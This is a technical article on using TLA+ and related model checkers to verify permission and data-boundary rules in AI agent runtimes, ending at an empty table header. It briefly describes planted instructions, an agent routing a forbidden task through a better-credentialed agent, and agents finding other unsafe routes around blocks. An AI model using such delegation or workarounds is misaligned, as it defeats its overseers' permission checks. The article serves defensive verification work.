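# Using lightweight formal methods to check safety specifications for AI agent systems

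## What a lightweight formal check is, and what it would check in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, querying a database, sending a message, or handing part of a job to another agent. This software, called the agent runtime, controls which actions are carried out. Its designers specify who may do what, when a person must approve an action, and which data must be kept separate, usually in prose and sometimes only in code. Lightweight formal methods are techniques for examining such a design mathematically with modest effort. An engineer writes a small mathematical description of the design, and a program searches it for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Engineers at Amazon and elsewhere have used these methods for years on cloud services, network protocols and processors.

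The practical question is whether a lightweight formal check can find a mistake in an agent's permissions before anyone writes the runtime. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, an introduction to the modelling language he designed, Leslie Lamport argues that testing code is a poor way to find basic design errors. He adds that when engineers find one late, they usually apply an ad hoc patch, which is unlikely to remove every instance of the problem and likely to introduce new ones.

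### The vocabulary, on one small design

A specification is a statement of what a system may do and what it must never do. Suppose a team is designing an agent that sends email, and the specification is that the agent must never send a message whose text the user has not approved. The team plans to enforce this with a flag. The agent writes a draft, the user reads and approves it, and the runtime turns the flag on. The agent can send a message only when the flag is on, and the run ends once a message is sent.

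A formal model is a simplified mathematical description of the design: its possible states and the steps between them. This one needs four variables: the current draft, the flag, the text the user last approved, and the text that went out. A state gives a value to all four at once. In TLA+, Lamport's language, two formulas fix everything the system can do. The initial condition describes the starting states (no draft, flag off, nothing approved, nothing sent). The next-state relation describes the allowed steps, which are to write or rewrite the draft, to approve it, and to send it. The sending step looks like this:

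```
Send == /\ flag = TRUE
        /\ sent = "none"
        /\ sent' = draft
        /\ UNCHANGED <<draft, flag, approved>>
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. So the formula is true of a pair of states exactly when the flag is on and nothing has been sent in the first state, and the draft has been sent and everything else is unchanged in the second.

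A property is a claim about the model's behaviour that is either true or false. The most useful sort is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. For the email agent, one invariant is that any text sent is the text the user approved. Liveness properties require that something eventually happens, for instance that every approved message is sent. Lamport observes that engineers often check only invariants, because errors of commission are more numerous and harder to find than errors of omission. Checking invariants suits permissions well, since an unauthorised action is an error of commission.

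The team's design breaks its invariant. The agent writes text A, the user approves A, the agent rewrites the draft as B, and the runtime sends B because the flag is still on. This sequence is a counterexample, which a model checker (the program that does the search) returns when a property fails. The team can fix the design by switching the flag off at every rewrite.

A bound is a limit on the number of agents, messages, steps or other items in the model, and a check is exhaustive only within its bounds. The important bound in this example is the number of different texts the model allows. The checker finds the flaw when the model allows two texts but reports no error when it allows only one, because a rewrite then changes nothing.

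### What makes a method lightweight

*Lightweight formal methods* (1996), by Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing, is the classic statement of the approach. They argue mostly from cost. Decades of experience with interactive theorem proving, in which a person guides a program through a mathematical proof, had shown that a proof usually costs ten times as much as the specification. Projects often could not afford even the specification. Jackson and Wing concluded that, outside safety-critical work, catching serious errors early was a more realistic aim than full verification, and that the analysis had to be automatic.

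Jackson and Wing proposed giving up completeness in four places. The language should be one that a tool can analyse, even if it expresses less. The model should cover only the details worth the effort, and its writers should know beforehand which risks it addresses and where it will be inadequate. The analysis should detect errors reliably, even though it can no longer prove their absence. Finally, engineers will have to combine several partial models to cover a large system, which Jackson and Wing admitted was not well understood. This problem applies directly to agent systems, because they join protocols and components from many suppliers.

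The email model is partial in this way. It has no recipients, attachments or network. A team worried about a message going to the wrong person would have to add recipients, because a clean result doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

A full proof, by contrast, shows that the property follows from the design for any number of texts or users. In his later article *Alloy* (2019), Jackson says that theorem provers offer expressive logics and trustworthy results, but that a failed proof attempt does not mean that no proof exists and gives the user no counterexample to learn from. Provers are therefore less useful when the property is false, which he calls the common case in design work.

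Testing runs the finished code on chosen cases. Jackson and Wing thought the trouble with testing for bugs is that "it fails to show their presence", because the cases an engineer tries are a minute proportion of those that can occur. They considered the familiar complaint, that testing can never show the absence of bugs, beside the point. To find the email flaw by testing, an engineer has to think of editing a message after its approval. The search finds that edit even though the invariant does not mention editing.

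The argument that model checking saves effort has shifted since 1996, and quite sharply in the past year. Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building model checkers for TLA+, says in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) that model checking used to give perhaps 80 percent of the confidence of a proof for 20 percent of the effort. After the advances in automated theorem proving of summer 2026, he writes, a team can pay a company for a decent chance of a machine-made correctness proof. He expects practice to split between such proofs and tightly controlled simulation of the real program. This looks right for designs that are already correct, but a faulty permission design can't be proved correct, and its designers first need to learn where it fails. They also need a formal model and an invariant whichever tool they use.

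### How the checkers search

TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, works by enumerating states one by one. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the procedure. TLC keeps a set of all the states it has found and a queue of those whose successors it has not yet examined. Starting with the initial states, it repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that one allowed step could produce from it. It ignores states it has already found. It checks each new state against the invariant, records it with a pointer to its predecessor, and adds it to the back of the queue. When a state violates the invariant, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state and prints the path.

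Because the queue is first in, first out, the search is breadth-first, spreading in layers. If TLC runs on a single worker thread, the first violation it finds therefore comes with the shortest possible path. To save memory, TLC keeps only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state in the set of known states. If two states shared a fingerprint, TLC would skip one of them, but this is very unlikely.

The email design is small enough to follow by hand. From one initial state, the first step leads to two new states (draft A or draft B), the second to two more (each draft approved), and the third to four. The tenth distinct state is one in which the unapproved text has been sent. In the repaired design, TLC would find 11 states, confirm that the invariant holds in all of them, and stop with an empty queue. TLC also reports deadlocks, which are states with no possible next step. The team would turn that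 report off here because a run is designed to end once the message is sent.

Most real designs have no natural upper limit, so the engineer has to impose one. Yu and colleagues give the example of a system of processors that exchange messages. The specification allows any number of processors and message queues of any length, and the engineer sets limits only for the check, using three processors with at most three waiting messages each.

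The weakness of enumeration is state explosion, in which the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts that run side by side. *State Space Explosion* (Kuppe, 2018) gives figures for a TLA+ model of a Linux lock. With one process using the lock, the model had 7 states and took one second to check. Two processes produced about 10,000 states and took roughly 30 seconds, and three produced about 36 million and took six minutes. Four produced more than 12 billion states and took days on a 32-core machine, even though TLC was treating interchangeable processes as one case. The repaired email design has the same problem. If ten drafts await approval at once, each in an independent copy of the design, the copies have 11¹⁰ joint states, or about 26 billion.

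Alloy instead uses a language of relations and logical constraints, suited to questions about structure, such as which agent holds which credential for which tool. The user limits the number of objects of each kind, and Alloy calls this limit the scope. Jackson shows why checking every state one by one is infeasible even for small scopes. A relation between two sets of five objects has 25 possible links, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁵, or over 33 million, possible relations. A very small design might have five such relations, and so about 10³⁷ states. Checking a billion states per second would take many times the age of the universe.

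The Alloy Analyzer turns the check into one large formula of yes/no variables and hands it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. Practical Alloy's *Model finding* explains the translation. Each possible link in each relation becomes one variable. The Analyzer rewrites "for all" as a chain of "and" over the finitely many objects, and "there exists" as a chain of "or". It then adds the design's constraints and the *negation* of the property under check. Any solution is a counterexample, an arrangement that obeys the design but breaks the property, and the Analyzer translates it back into the terms of the model. In the tutorial's example, a toy file system with at most two objects of each kind, the relations come to 18 variables. Much larger scopes remain practical because a solver can rule out enormous numbers of combinations without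 trying each one.

If the solver finds no counterexample, none exists within the scope. One may still exist beyond it, but Jackson's "small scope hypothesis" is that most bugs have small counterexamples. He cites many case studies in which a small scope would have been enough to find every bug discovered. These studies support the hypothesis, but the evidence is somewhat circular because they would miss bugs that appear only in a large scope.

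Symbolic model checkers such as Apalache apply a similar idea to TLA+ steps. *Model Checkers*, a documentation page for Quint, a newer specification language that uses both TLC and Apalache, gives the example of a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one at each step. The property is that the counter never equals 2. Apalache writes equations for the counter's value at the start, after one step and after two, adds the condition that the last value is 2, and uses a constraint solver to check whether all of these can be true together. They can, so the property fails. The equations cover a fixed number of steps, ten by default. With a limit of one step, Apalache would not find this violation, and with a limit of three it would miss the email flaw, which takes four steps.

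Lamport notes in *TLA+ Tools* that Apalache can also avoid the step limit by checking inductive invariants, which cover runs of any length. An inductive invariant holds at the start and still holds after every possible step from any state that satisfies it, so checking the starting states and single steps is enough. In the repaired email design, the original invariant becomes inductive when combined with the condition "whenever the flag is on, the approved text is the current draft". Finding such a condition takes thought, especially in larger designs.

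None of these tools is best in every case. TLC can check runs of any length, but only if the system has few enough states to enumerate. Apalache can handle ranges of numbers too large for TLC to enumerate. However, a small change to a formula can turn an Apalache check that took under a second into one that doesn't finish in the time allowed, a drawback Helwer describes as common to symbolic checkers. He thinks enumeration has survived because any software engineer can understand it.

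### What an agent runtime consists of

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a system with a host agent at the top, which receives the user's request. Inside the host agent, a language model interprets the request, and a session manager keeps the conversation's context and the user's stored credentials. A registry lists the available tools and other agents and what each can do. An orchestrator splits the job into sub-tasks, sends them out in the right order and gathers the results. The paper's example is a financial planner in which one agent collects market data, another calculates the risk, and a third calls a bank's software to make the investment.

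Approvals and sandboxes also matter for permissions. An approval is a point where the runtime stops and waits for a person to agree. A sandbox is an environment where a tool's code runs with restricted access to files and the network, so that a mistake elsewhere does less damage. Apart from the language model, all of these parts are ordinary software that follows rules somebody wrote, and an engineer can describe those rules as states and steps.

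Two standards govern much of the communication between the parts of an agent system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which a host application runs several clients, and each client talks to exactly one server, which offers tools or data. The host controls which connections exist, enforces consent and handles the user's authorisation decisions. One design principle is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. This principle is a safety specification in prose, and whoever writes the host has to enforce it.

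The same version of MCP retired protocol-level sessions, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, an identifier that the language model passes back as an argument. An up-to-date formal model therefore has to treat handles as values that are visible to the language model and could be passed to the wrong tool. A tool that needs the user's agreement now returns a request for input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. An obvious invariant for that exchange is that the repeated call carries the arguments the user agreed to, which is the same problem as in the email example.

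The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) covers delegation. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send that agent tasks. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0, its first stable specification, followed in March 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) distinguishes A2A, which connects agents across organisations, from MCP, which connects an agent to its tools and data. Agents can cooperate over A2A without sharing internal memory. This protects each agent, but it also means that the agent receiving a task has no information about the sender's permissions beyond what the message or the runtime provides.

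### Permission flaws, boundary flaws and bad judgement

A permission flaw is a design error that lets a user, agent or tool gain or use authority it was not meant to have. Suppose a scheduling assistant may read a shared calendar but not change it. It asks a booking agent, which may change the calendar, to move a meeting. The runtime checks only the booking agent's permissions, so the booking agent moves the meeting. Allegrini and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool passes an innocent-sounding task to one that has the credentials. Every check succeeds in both cases, but the design omits a check on the requesting agent's permissions.

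A boundary flaw is a design error that lets data or instructions cross between parts of a system that were meant to be separate. Suppose a user connects a private notebook and a weather service to the same assistant. The runtime forwards the whole conversation, including a notebook page about a surprise party, to give the weather service context for a question about Saturday. The weather service has now received private data it should not have, even though no part of the system exceeded its permissions.

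An engineer can write the rule against either flaw as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state of the runtime. One invariant would require that every calendar change have a requester entitled to make it, and the other that no message to another server contain notebook text. The check treats the language model as able to propose any step at any time, and tests whether the runtime could ever allow a forbidden one. In the email design, it doesn't matter why the agent rewrote the draft, because a harmless correction and an instruction planted in an incoming message produce the same step.

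An invariant over the flag and the calendar permissions cannot establish whether the approved email is accurate or whether moving the meeting was a good idea. Those are matters of the language model's judgement. Much of the research on formal verification for agents is nevertheless about the model's choices. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and framed the problem as checking a plan, the sequence of actions that a language model has generated for one task, against a safety property. Each new plan needs its own check, whereas a check of the runtime's rules holds until someone changes the design.

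The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools. Blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication. An exhaustive search of a design is good at finding other routes to a forbidden result, as long as the engineer has included the steps of those routes in the model. The low rate of correctly finished tasks is a separate problem, which a runtime with flawless permissions could still have.

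## A permission design checked step by step, and what the result proves

Suppose an agent runtime has three principals, meaning parties that can hold permissions: its Owner and two agents, A and B. Its two permissions are "pair", which lets the holder connect a new device, and "admin", which gives full control of the runtime. The Owner holds both, A holds "pair", and B holds nothing. Either agent may request one permission at a time for itself, and the request stays on the pending list even after someone approves it. Anyone who holds "pair" may approve any pending request. The specification is that only the Owner ever holds "admin". This design has a flaw, and agent software already in use has had a very similar one.

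### The model and its counterexample

The formal model needs two variables, `held` for the permissions and `pending` for the requests. In TLA+ the starting state is:

```
Init == /\ held = [Owner |-> {"pair", "admin"}, A |-> {"pair"}, B |-> {}]
        /\ pending = {}
```

The first line makes `held` a table with one entry per principal. The arrow `|->` links each principal to a set of permissions, and `{}` is the empty set. The second line means that nobody has asked for anything yet. A request looks like this:

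```
Request(p, r) == /\ pending' = pending \union {<<p, r>>}
                 /\ UNCHANGED held
```

Principal `p` asks for permission `r`. The first line adds the entry `<<p, r>>` to the pending requests, and the second leaves everyone's permissions alone. Approval takes four lines:

```
Approve(q, p, r) == /\ "pair" \in held[q]
                    /\ <<p, r>> \in pending
                    /\ held' = [held EXCEPT ![p] = @ \union {r}]
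                    /\ UNCHANGED pending
```

Here `q` is the approver. The first line requires that `q` hold "pair" (`\in` means "is in"), and the second that the request be pending. The third adds `r` to what `p` holds: `EXCEPT ![p]` changes only the entry for `p`, and `@` stands for that entry's old value. The last line keeps the request on the list. Two more definitions complete the model:

```
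Next == \E q, p \in {"A", "B"}, r \in {"pair", "admin"} :
            Request(p, r) \/ Approve(q, p, r)

OnlyOwnerIsAdmin == \A p \in {"A", "B"} : "admin" \notin held[p]
```

The symbol `\E` means "there exists", `\/` means "or", and `\A` means "for all". So a step is possible if some choice of `q`, `p` and `r` makes it a request or an approval. The invariant is that neither agent holds "admin".

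The Owner takes no steps in this model because it could hand out "admin" at any time, and the check would then fail for a reason everyone already knew. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) advised leaving trusted parties out of a test like this one in *Protection in Operating Systems*.

TLC begins with the starting state, where the invariant holds. One step leads to four new states, one for each request the agents can make, and the invariant holds in those too. The second step breaks it:

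| Step | A holds | B holds | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pair | nothing | none |
| B requests admin | pair | nothing | B: admin |
| A approves | pair | admin | B: admin |

In another counterexample of the same length, A requests "admin" and approves its own request. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so the team sees only one of the two. A team that saw A approving itself might forbid self-approval and think the problem was solved, although B could still get "admin" through A. Lamport warned about this sort of ad hoc patch, and rerunning the check immediately shows that it is inadequate.

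### The repair and its 24 states

The underlying mistake is that the rule checks whether the approver may approve, without checking what it is giving away. One more line in `Approve` fixes this:

```
                    /\ r \in held[q]
```

An approver can now grant only what it holds. Neither agent holds "admin", so neither can grant it.

The repaired model has few enough states to count by hand. There are four possible requests (two agents, two permissions), and each is either on the pending list or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists. The only change in permissions that can occur is B gaining "pair". While B lacks it, all 16 lists are reachable. Once B has it, B's request for "pair" must be on the list, because requests are never removed, but each of the other three may or may not be. That gives 2³ = 8 more states, so TLC should report 24 distinct states and no error. If it reports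 a different number of states, the team has not written the model it intended.

The extra line in the repaired design removes all the bad states and no good ones. In the flawed design, A's request for "pair" is either absent or pending, and each of the other three requests can be absent, pending or granted, so there are 2 × 3³ = 54 reachable states. The bad states are the 30 in which an agent holds "admin". The other 24 are exactly the states of the repaired design.

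It doesn't settle everything about delegation, because when A approves B's request for "pair", B becomes an approver too. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), which traces sixty years of access control, describes this as a problem agents inherit from older systems built on capabilities (transferable tokens of authority). In those systems, passing on a capability is easy, but passing on a weaker version of it is hard. If the team wants B to connect devices without being able to approve requests, it needs to split "pair" into two permissions.

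### An approval that outlives the permission

So far nobody can lose a permission. Suppose the Owner can now withdraw one from an agent, and suppose the runtime issues a ticket whenever someone approves a request. The agent presents the ticket later, when it uses the permission. The model gets a set called `tickets`, to which `Approve` now adds `<<p, r>>`, and two new steps:

```
Revoke(p, r) == /\ held' = [held EXCEPT ![p] = @ \ {r}]
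                /\ UNCHANGED <<pending, tickets, staleUse>>

Use(p, r) == /\ <<p, r>> \in tickets
             /\ staleUse' = (r \notin held[p])
             /\ UNCHANGED <<held, pending, tickets>>
```

`Revoke` removes `r` from what `p` holds (the backslash means "without"). `Use` requires only a ticket. The variable `staleUse` has no counterpart in the runtime. It starts as false and records, at each use, whether the agent lacked the permission. The second invariant, `staleUse = FALSE`, requires the agent to still hold the permission at every use. This matches the usual definition of access control, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states as a requirement that each operation be consistent with the rights its requester had in the state just before.

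The invariant fails after four steps. B requests "pair", A approves, the Owner withdraws B's "pair", and B uses the ticket. Each rule worked as written, but the ticket stayed valid after the Owner withdrew the permission. Making `Use` check the permission as well as the ticket fixes the design, as does making `Revoke` cancel the ticket.

Both invariants then hold, but the design still allows a result the Owner may not want. Suppose A has given B "pair" and has its own request for "pair" pending. If the Owner then withdraws A's "pair", B can approve the old request and A gets the permission back. TLC reports no violation because neither invariant requires a withdrawal to last. The team may want this behaviour, for instance if B is a supervisor, but it has to decide, and add a third invariant if withdrawals should last.

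### The language model as an arbitrary chooser

`Next` lists the steps that the runtime permits without determining which one happens or why, and TLC follows all of them. The formal model therefore doesn't need to describe how a language model chooses. If A is a language model, at each point it either takes a permitted step or does nothing, so TLC has already examined any run it can produce. If none of those runs breaks the invariant, A can't break it either. This result applies whether the language model is careful, careless, or following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, and it still applies if the language model is later replaced.

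*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a blog post from February 2026, similarly treats the language model as a process that may return any string at every step, and the check covers the software around it. Hillel Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* uses the same technique for hostile participants in a protocol, who can do everything an ordinary participant can and more.

The argument depends on `Next` containing every step the real agent can take. Suppose A can also run shell commands, and those commands can edit the file where the runtime keeps its permission table. The real A can then take a step that `Next` lacks, so the clean result doesn't apply. If an engineer adds that step, letting A set `held` to anything, the checker finds a one-step counterexample. A reviewer's time is therefore best spent checking that `Next` is complete, which matters far more than any assumption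 about how the language model behaves.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that checks a particular language model's choices in tasks where each decision depends only on the current state. The tool turns each state into a prompt, asks the language model for an action, and builds only the states that those actions lead to. A checker for probabilistic systems then tests the result. Unlike a check with the arbitrary chooser, this can establish how likely an outcome is. However, it needs a language model that gives identical answers to identical prompts, and the verdict applies only to that language model with those prompts.

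One drawback of treating the language model as arbitrary is false alarms. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that an analysis that allows more behaviour than the real system has will not miss a violation, but may report some that cannot happen. Suppose that B could join only by entering a secret 128-bit code. A process that may output any string may output the right code, so the checker reports a break-in that depends on a practically impossible guess. To rule this out, the engineer has to restrict the chooser to codes it has already seen. According to the February post, it is hard in practice to tell a real architectural flaw from an artefact of this kind. For small permission designs the difficulty seems manageable, since a counterexample of two or four steps takes a minute to read. It would be a bigger problem in a model with dozens of tools.

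The result also doesn't show whether the design is useful. If the team deleted `Approve` altogether, the invariant would still hold, but no agent would ever gain a permission. To catch this kind of problem, the team can use TLC to check a claim that should be false, such as that B never holds "pair". TLC should find a counterexample in which B requests "pair" and A approves. If it finds no such run, the repair has blocked the legitimate route along with the bad one.

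Wayne's post describes an error of this type. He modelled a controller that keeps a quantity within a target range while the outside world disturbs it, and TLC confirmed that the controller settles down if the world acts only finitely many times. Markus Kuppe, TLC's lead developer, then noticed that Wayne's definition of a world step also covered every controller step. Since the controller never stops acting, the "if" part was never true, and TLC would have confirmed any conclusion. Wayne corrected the definition, and the corrected property held.

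### Why no program can check every permission system

The pairing model has three principals, but Harrison and colleagues proved in 1976 that no program can determine, for every permission system, regardless of size, whether a right can spread to someone who shouldn't have it.

The model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or process) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system changes the table through a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a sequence of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that didn't have it, and the system is safe for that right if it cannot leak.

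The proof shows that a permission system can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with new ones. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, the command also creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every machine, whether it will reach its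 final state, so no program can decide safety for every permission system.

Harrison and colleagues also found that a program can decide some cases, including "mono-operational" systems, in which every command performs a single operation. The original pairing design, without revocation, fits this description. Its rights are "pair", "admin" and two markers for pending requests, and each request or approval enters one right. Each useful step must put a new right in a cell, which limits the length of the shortest leak. Harrison and colleagues bound it by *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps, where *g* is the number of rights, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects. With four rights and the two agents as the only subjects and objects, the bound is 37 steps. A program could try every sequence up to that length, and here it would find a leak after two steps.

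They called mono-operational systems "not terribly realistic". A runtime that lets an agent start a sub-agent and give it a permission isn't mono-operational, because it needs a command with two operations. It also allows new subjects without limit, which the Turing machine proof relies on. Safety becomes decidable if a system has no commands that create anything, but Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, safety remains undecidable in systems where rights can be added but never revoked.

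*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, found and corrected mistakes in the 1976 paper decades later, after several textbooks had copied one of them. The proof for mono-operational systems assumed that deletions never matter. But under the paper's definition, a right leaks when it is added to a cell that lacked it immediately before, so taking "pair" away from A and then giving it back counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant that a right leaks when it appears where it was absent at the start. They showed that safety is undecidable under that definition too, and that the mono-operational case is as hard as first claimed. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), which studies a newer access-control model, cites their careful definitions as its direct inspiration.

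This probably shouldn't worry someone designing an agent runtime much. Harrison and colleagues compared their theorem to the known fact that no program can decide whether an arbitrary programming-language grammar is ambiguous, even though people routinely prove that a particular grammar isn't. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of Matt Bishop's textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific protection system that same year whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

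The repaired pairing rule is another individual case with an easy answer. No agent holds "admin" at the start. An approver can grant only what it holds, so if no agent holds "admin" before a step, none holds it afterwards. This proves that no agent ever gets "admin", however many agents there are, including sub-agents created later, provided that each starts without it. A designer can choose rules simple enough to prove safe, even though the theorem rules out a universal checker.

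Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend this work to agents that write and run programs. They prove that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. They construct an agent that runs some harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs the dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program therefore requires predicting whether the harmless one finishes, which is impossible in general. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but, again, PSPACE-complete. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

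The paper's title is broader than its result. Franco and Gershenson's theorem rules out checking a specification such as "the agent never runs harmful code", because that depends on what arbitrary code does. `OnlyOwnerIsAdmin` can still be checked because it depends only on a table that the runtime controls. This is a good reason to write safety specifications about permissions and approvals wherever possible, and to run code in a sandbox whose rules an engineer can check in the same way.

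### How far a small check reaches

Most designs have no one-line proof, so the team has to rely on checking a model with a few agents and a few requests. The small-scope hypothesis is the reason to run such a check, but the model's size still matters. In the pairing design with self-approval banned, TLC finds no flaw when the model has only one agent, but it finds the flaw when there are two. Adding a third agent produces more states but no new kind of flaw.

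Jackson's case studies are somewhat circular evidence for the hypothesis, and failures that users ran into on their own are better evidence. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Almost all of them could be reproduced with three or fewer machines. Nobody had filtered these failures by size, so the finding is not circular. However, it concerns databases and file systems rather than permissions, so it may not hold for agents.

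The evidence gives less support for a small limit on the number of steps than on the number of agents. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used language models to write TLA+ models of 48 existing systems and found 200 bugs by model checking. The median counterexample was 9 steps long, and about a tenth had 18 steps or more. Almost all came from breadth-first searches, so they are the shortest possible. Apalache, with its default limit of ten steps, would have missed many of these bugs. The figures also leave out any bug too deep for the search to reach. A team that limits steps should probably allow at least twenty, even if three agents are enough.

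Checking within a small bound misses some flaws. For example, a runtime that remembers only the last ten permissions it has withdrawn behaves correctly in every model with ten or fewer withdrawals and fails at the eleventh. Reducing the constant from ten to two in the model exposes the flaw at the third withdrawal, but an engineer would think of doing that only if they already suspected the constant. For some formulas, a theorem can replace the small scope hypothesis. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches one that gives such formulas a threshold scope. If the analyzer finds no counterexample at the threshold, none exists at any size. Alloy users have modelled a calendar agent, among other designs, and a threshold would spare them from guessing the scope.

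### Secrecy takes two runs

An invariant describes one run at a time, which is enough for permissions but not always for boundary flaws. Suppose A's requests are confidential, and the runtime numbers all requests in order of arrival and returns each number to the requester. If B makes its first request and receives number 2, it can infer that A has requested something.

That run contains no forbidden event, since B made a request and received a receipt for it. The leak shows only when that run is compared with another in which B does the same thing, A does nothing, and B receives number 1. An engineer who already suspects the numbering can write an invariant against it, but the general rule, that B's view must not depend on what A does, can be checked only by comparing runs.

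Clarkson and Schneider called rules of this kind *hyperproperties* and developed a theory of them. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all of its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each treated as a set of runs, so it can require that runs relate to one another. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that no ordinary property could express. A requirement on average response time over all runs is another example.

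Self-composition brings many hyperproperties within reach of an ordinary checker. The engineer makes two copies of every variable, so that a single state of the new model describes two runs side by side. B takes the same steps in both copies, while A acts freely in each. The rule then becomes an ordinary invariant:

```
SameView == replyToB1 = replyToB2
```

TLC finds a two-step violation in which A makes a request in the first copy only and B makes one in both. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works with *k* copies whenever *k* finite runs are enough to demonstrate a violation. For example, if a system splits a secret into three shares, checking that its runs never jointly reveal all three takes three copies. Each added copy makes the search larger. Two independent copies of the 24-state pairing model have 576 joint states, which are easy to search, but two copies of a million-state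 model would have a trillion.

Some secrecy rules don't fit this pattern, because they require that a certain other run *exist*. One such rule is that every output B sees must also have been possible with different secrets. No finite collection of runs can refute such a rule, since the required run might exist outside the collection. Schneider, in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, describes how to use self-composition and the TLA tools on a larger class of hyperproperties, including all those he had seen that express security conditions. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the specialised logics and checking methods that researchers have since developed.

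These "another run must exist" rules also invalidate the arbitrary-chooser argument. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret, because both outputs are always possible. A system that always outputs the secret violates that rule, even though every one of its runs is also a possible run of the first system.

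A language model that has read a secret is in the same position. In the formal model it may output anything, so its possible outputs look independent of the secret, but the real language model may repeat what it read. Invariants do not have this weakness, and neither do the rules that two runs can refute, because removing runs from a system can't introduce a violation of either. For data that a language model has read, it is safer to use an invariant that treats everything the language model writes afterwards as containing that data, although this will also block some harmless messages.

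### The design and the code

These results apply only to the formal model. Suppose a programmer implements the repaired design with a correct `Approve` function, and a colleague later adds a web page for approving requests that updates the permission table directly instead of calling `Approve`. B can now get "admin" through the page. Checking the TLA+ file still finds 24 states and no error, because the file doesn't model the page. In the practitioner's guide *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, Phoenix warns that "the proof means nothing" if the model diverges from the code.

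Code can include every check in the model and still behave differently. In the model, `Use` tests the permission and acts on it in a single indivisible step. Code usually reads the permission, does some other work and then acts, and the Owner may withdraw the permission in between. This brings back the stale approval, even though the program appears to follow the repaired design line by line. TLC will find the problem if the engineer splits `Use` into two steps in the model, but this requires knowing how the code works.

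Sometimes code departs from the published design on purpose. Cheng and colleagues describe how MongoDB, a database that follows the Raft replication protocol, lets operators choose faster writes. With that setting, MongoDB reports an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, before they have saved it to disk. An invariant copied from the published protocol would be wrong for that system, so Cheng and colleagues had to derive a weaker one from the code's history.

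The usual remedy is trace validation. Engineers log the steps the running code takes and check whether the formal model allows each recorded sequence. If it doesn't, the first step it forbids shows where the code and the model differ. The method covers only recorded runs, so it would catch the new approval page only if someone used the page, while logging was on, to grant a permission the model forbids.

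## Industrial reports of design errors found with TLA+ and model checking

Most of the published evidence that model checking finds errors in real designs comes from companies that run large databases, storage services and networks. The best-known evidence is Amazon's. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) described three years of work with TLA+, and a revised version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, appeared the next year. By then, seven teams were using TLA+ and had applied it to ten large systems.

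### Amazon's first ten systems

Newcombe and colleagues give figures for six components. The line counts exclude comments. PlusCal is a notation closer to ordinary programming than TLA+ is, and a tool translates it into TLA+.

| Service | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
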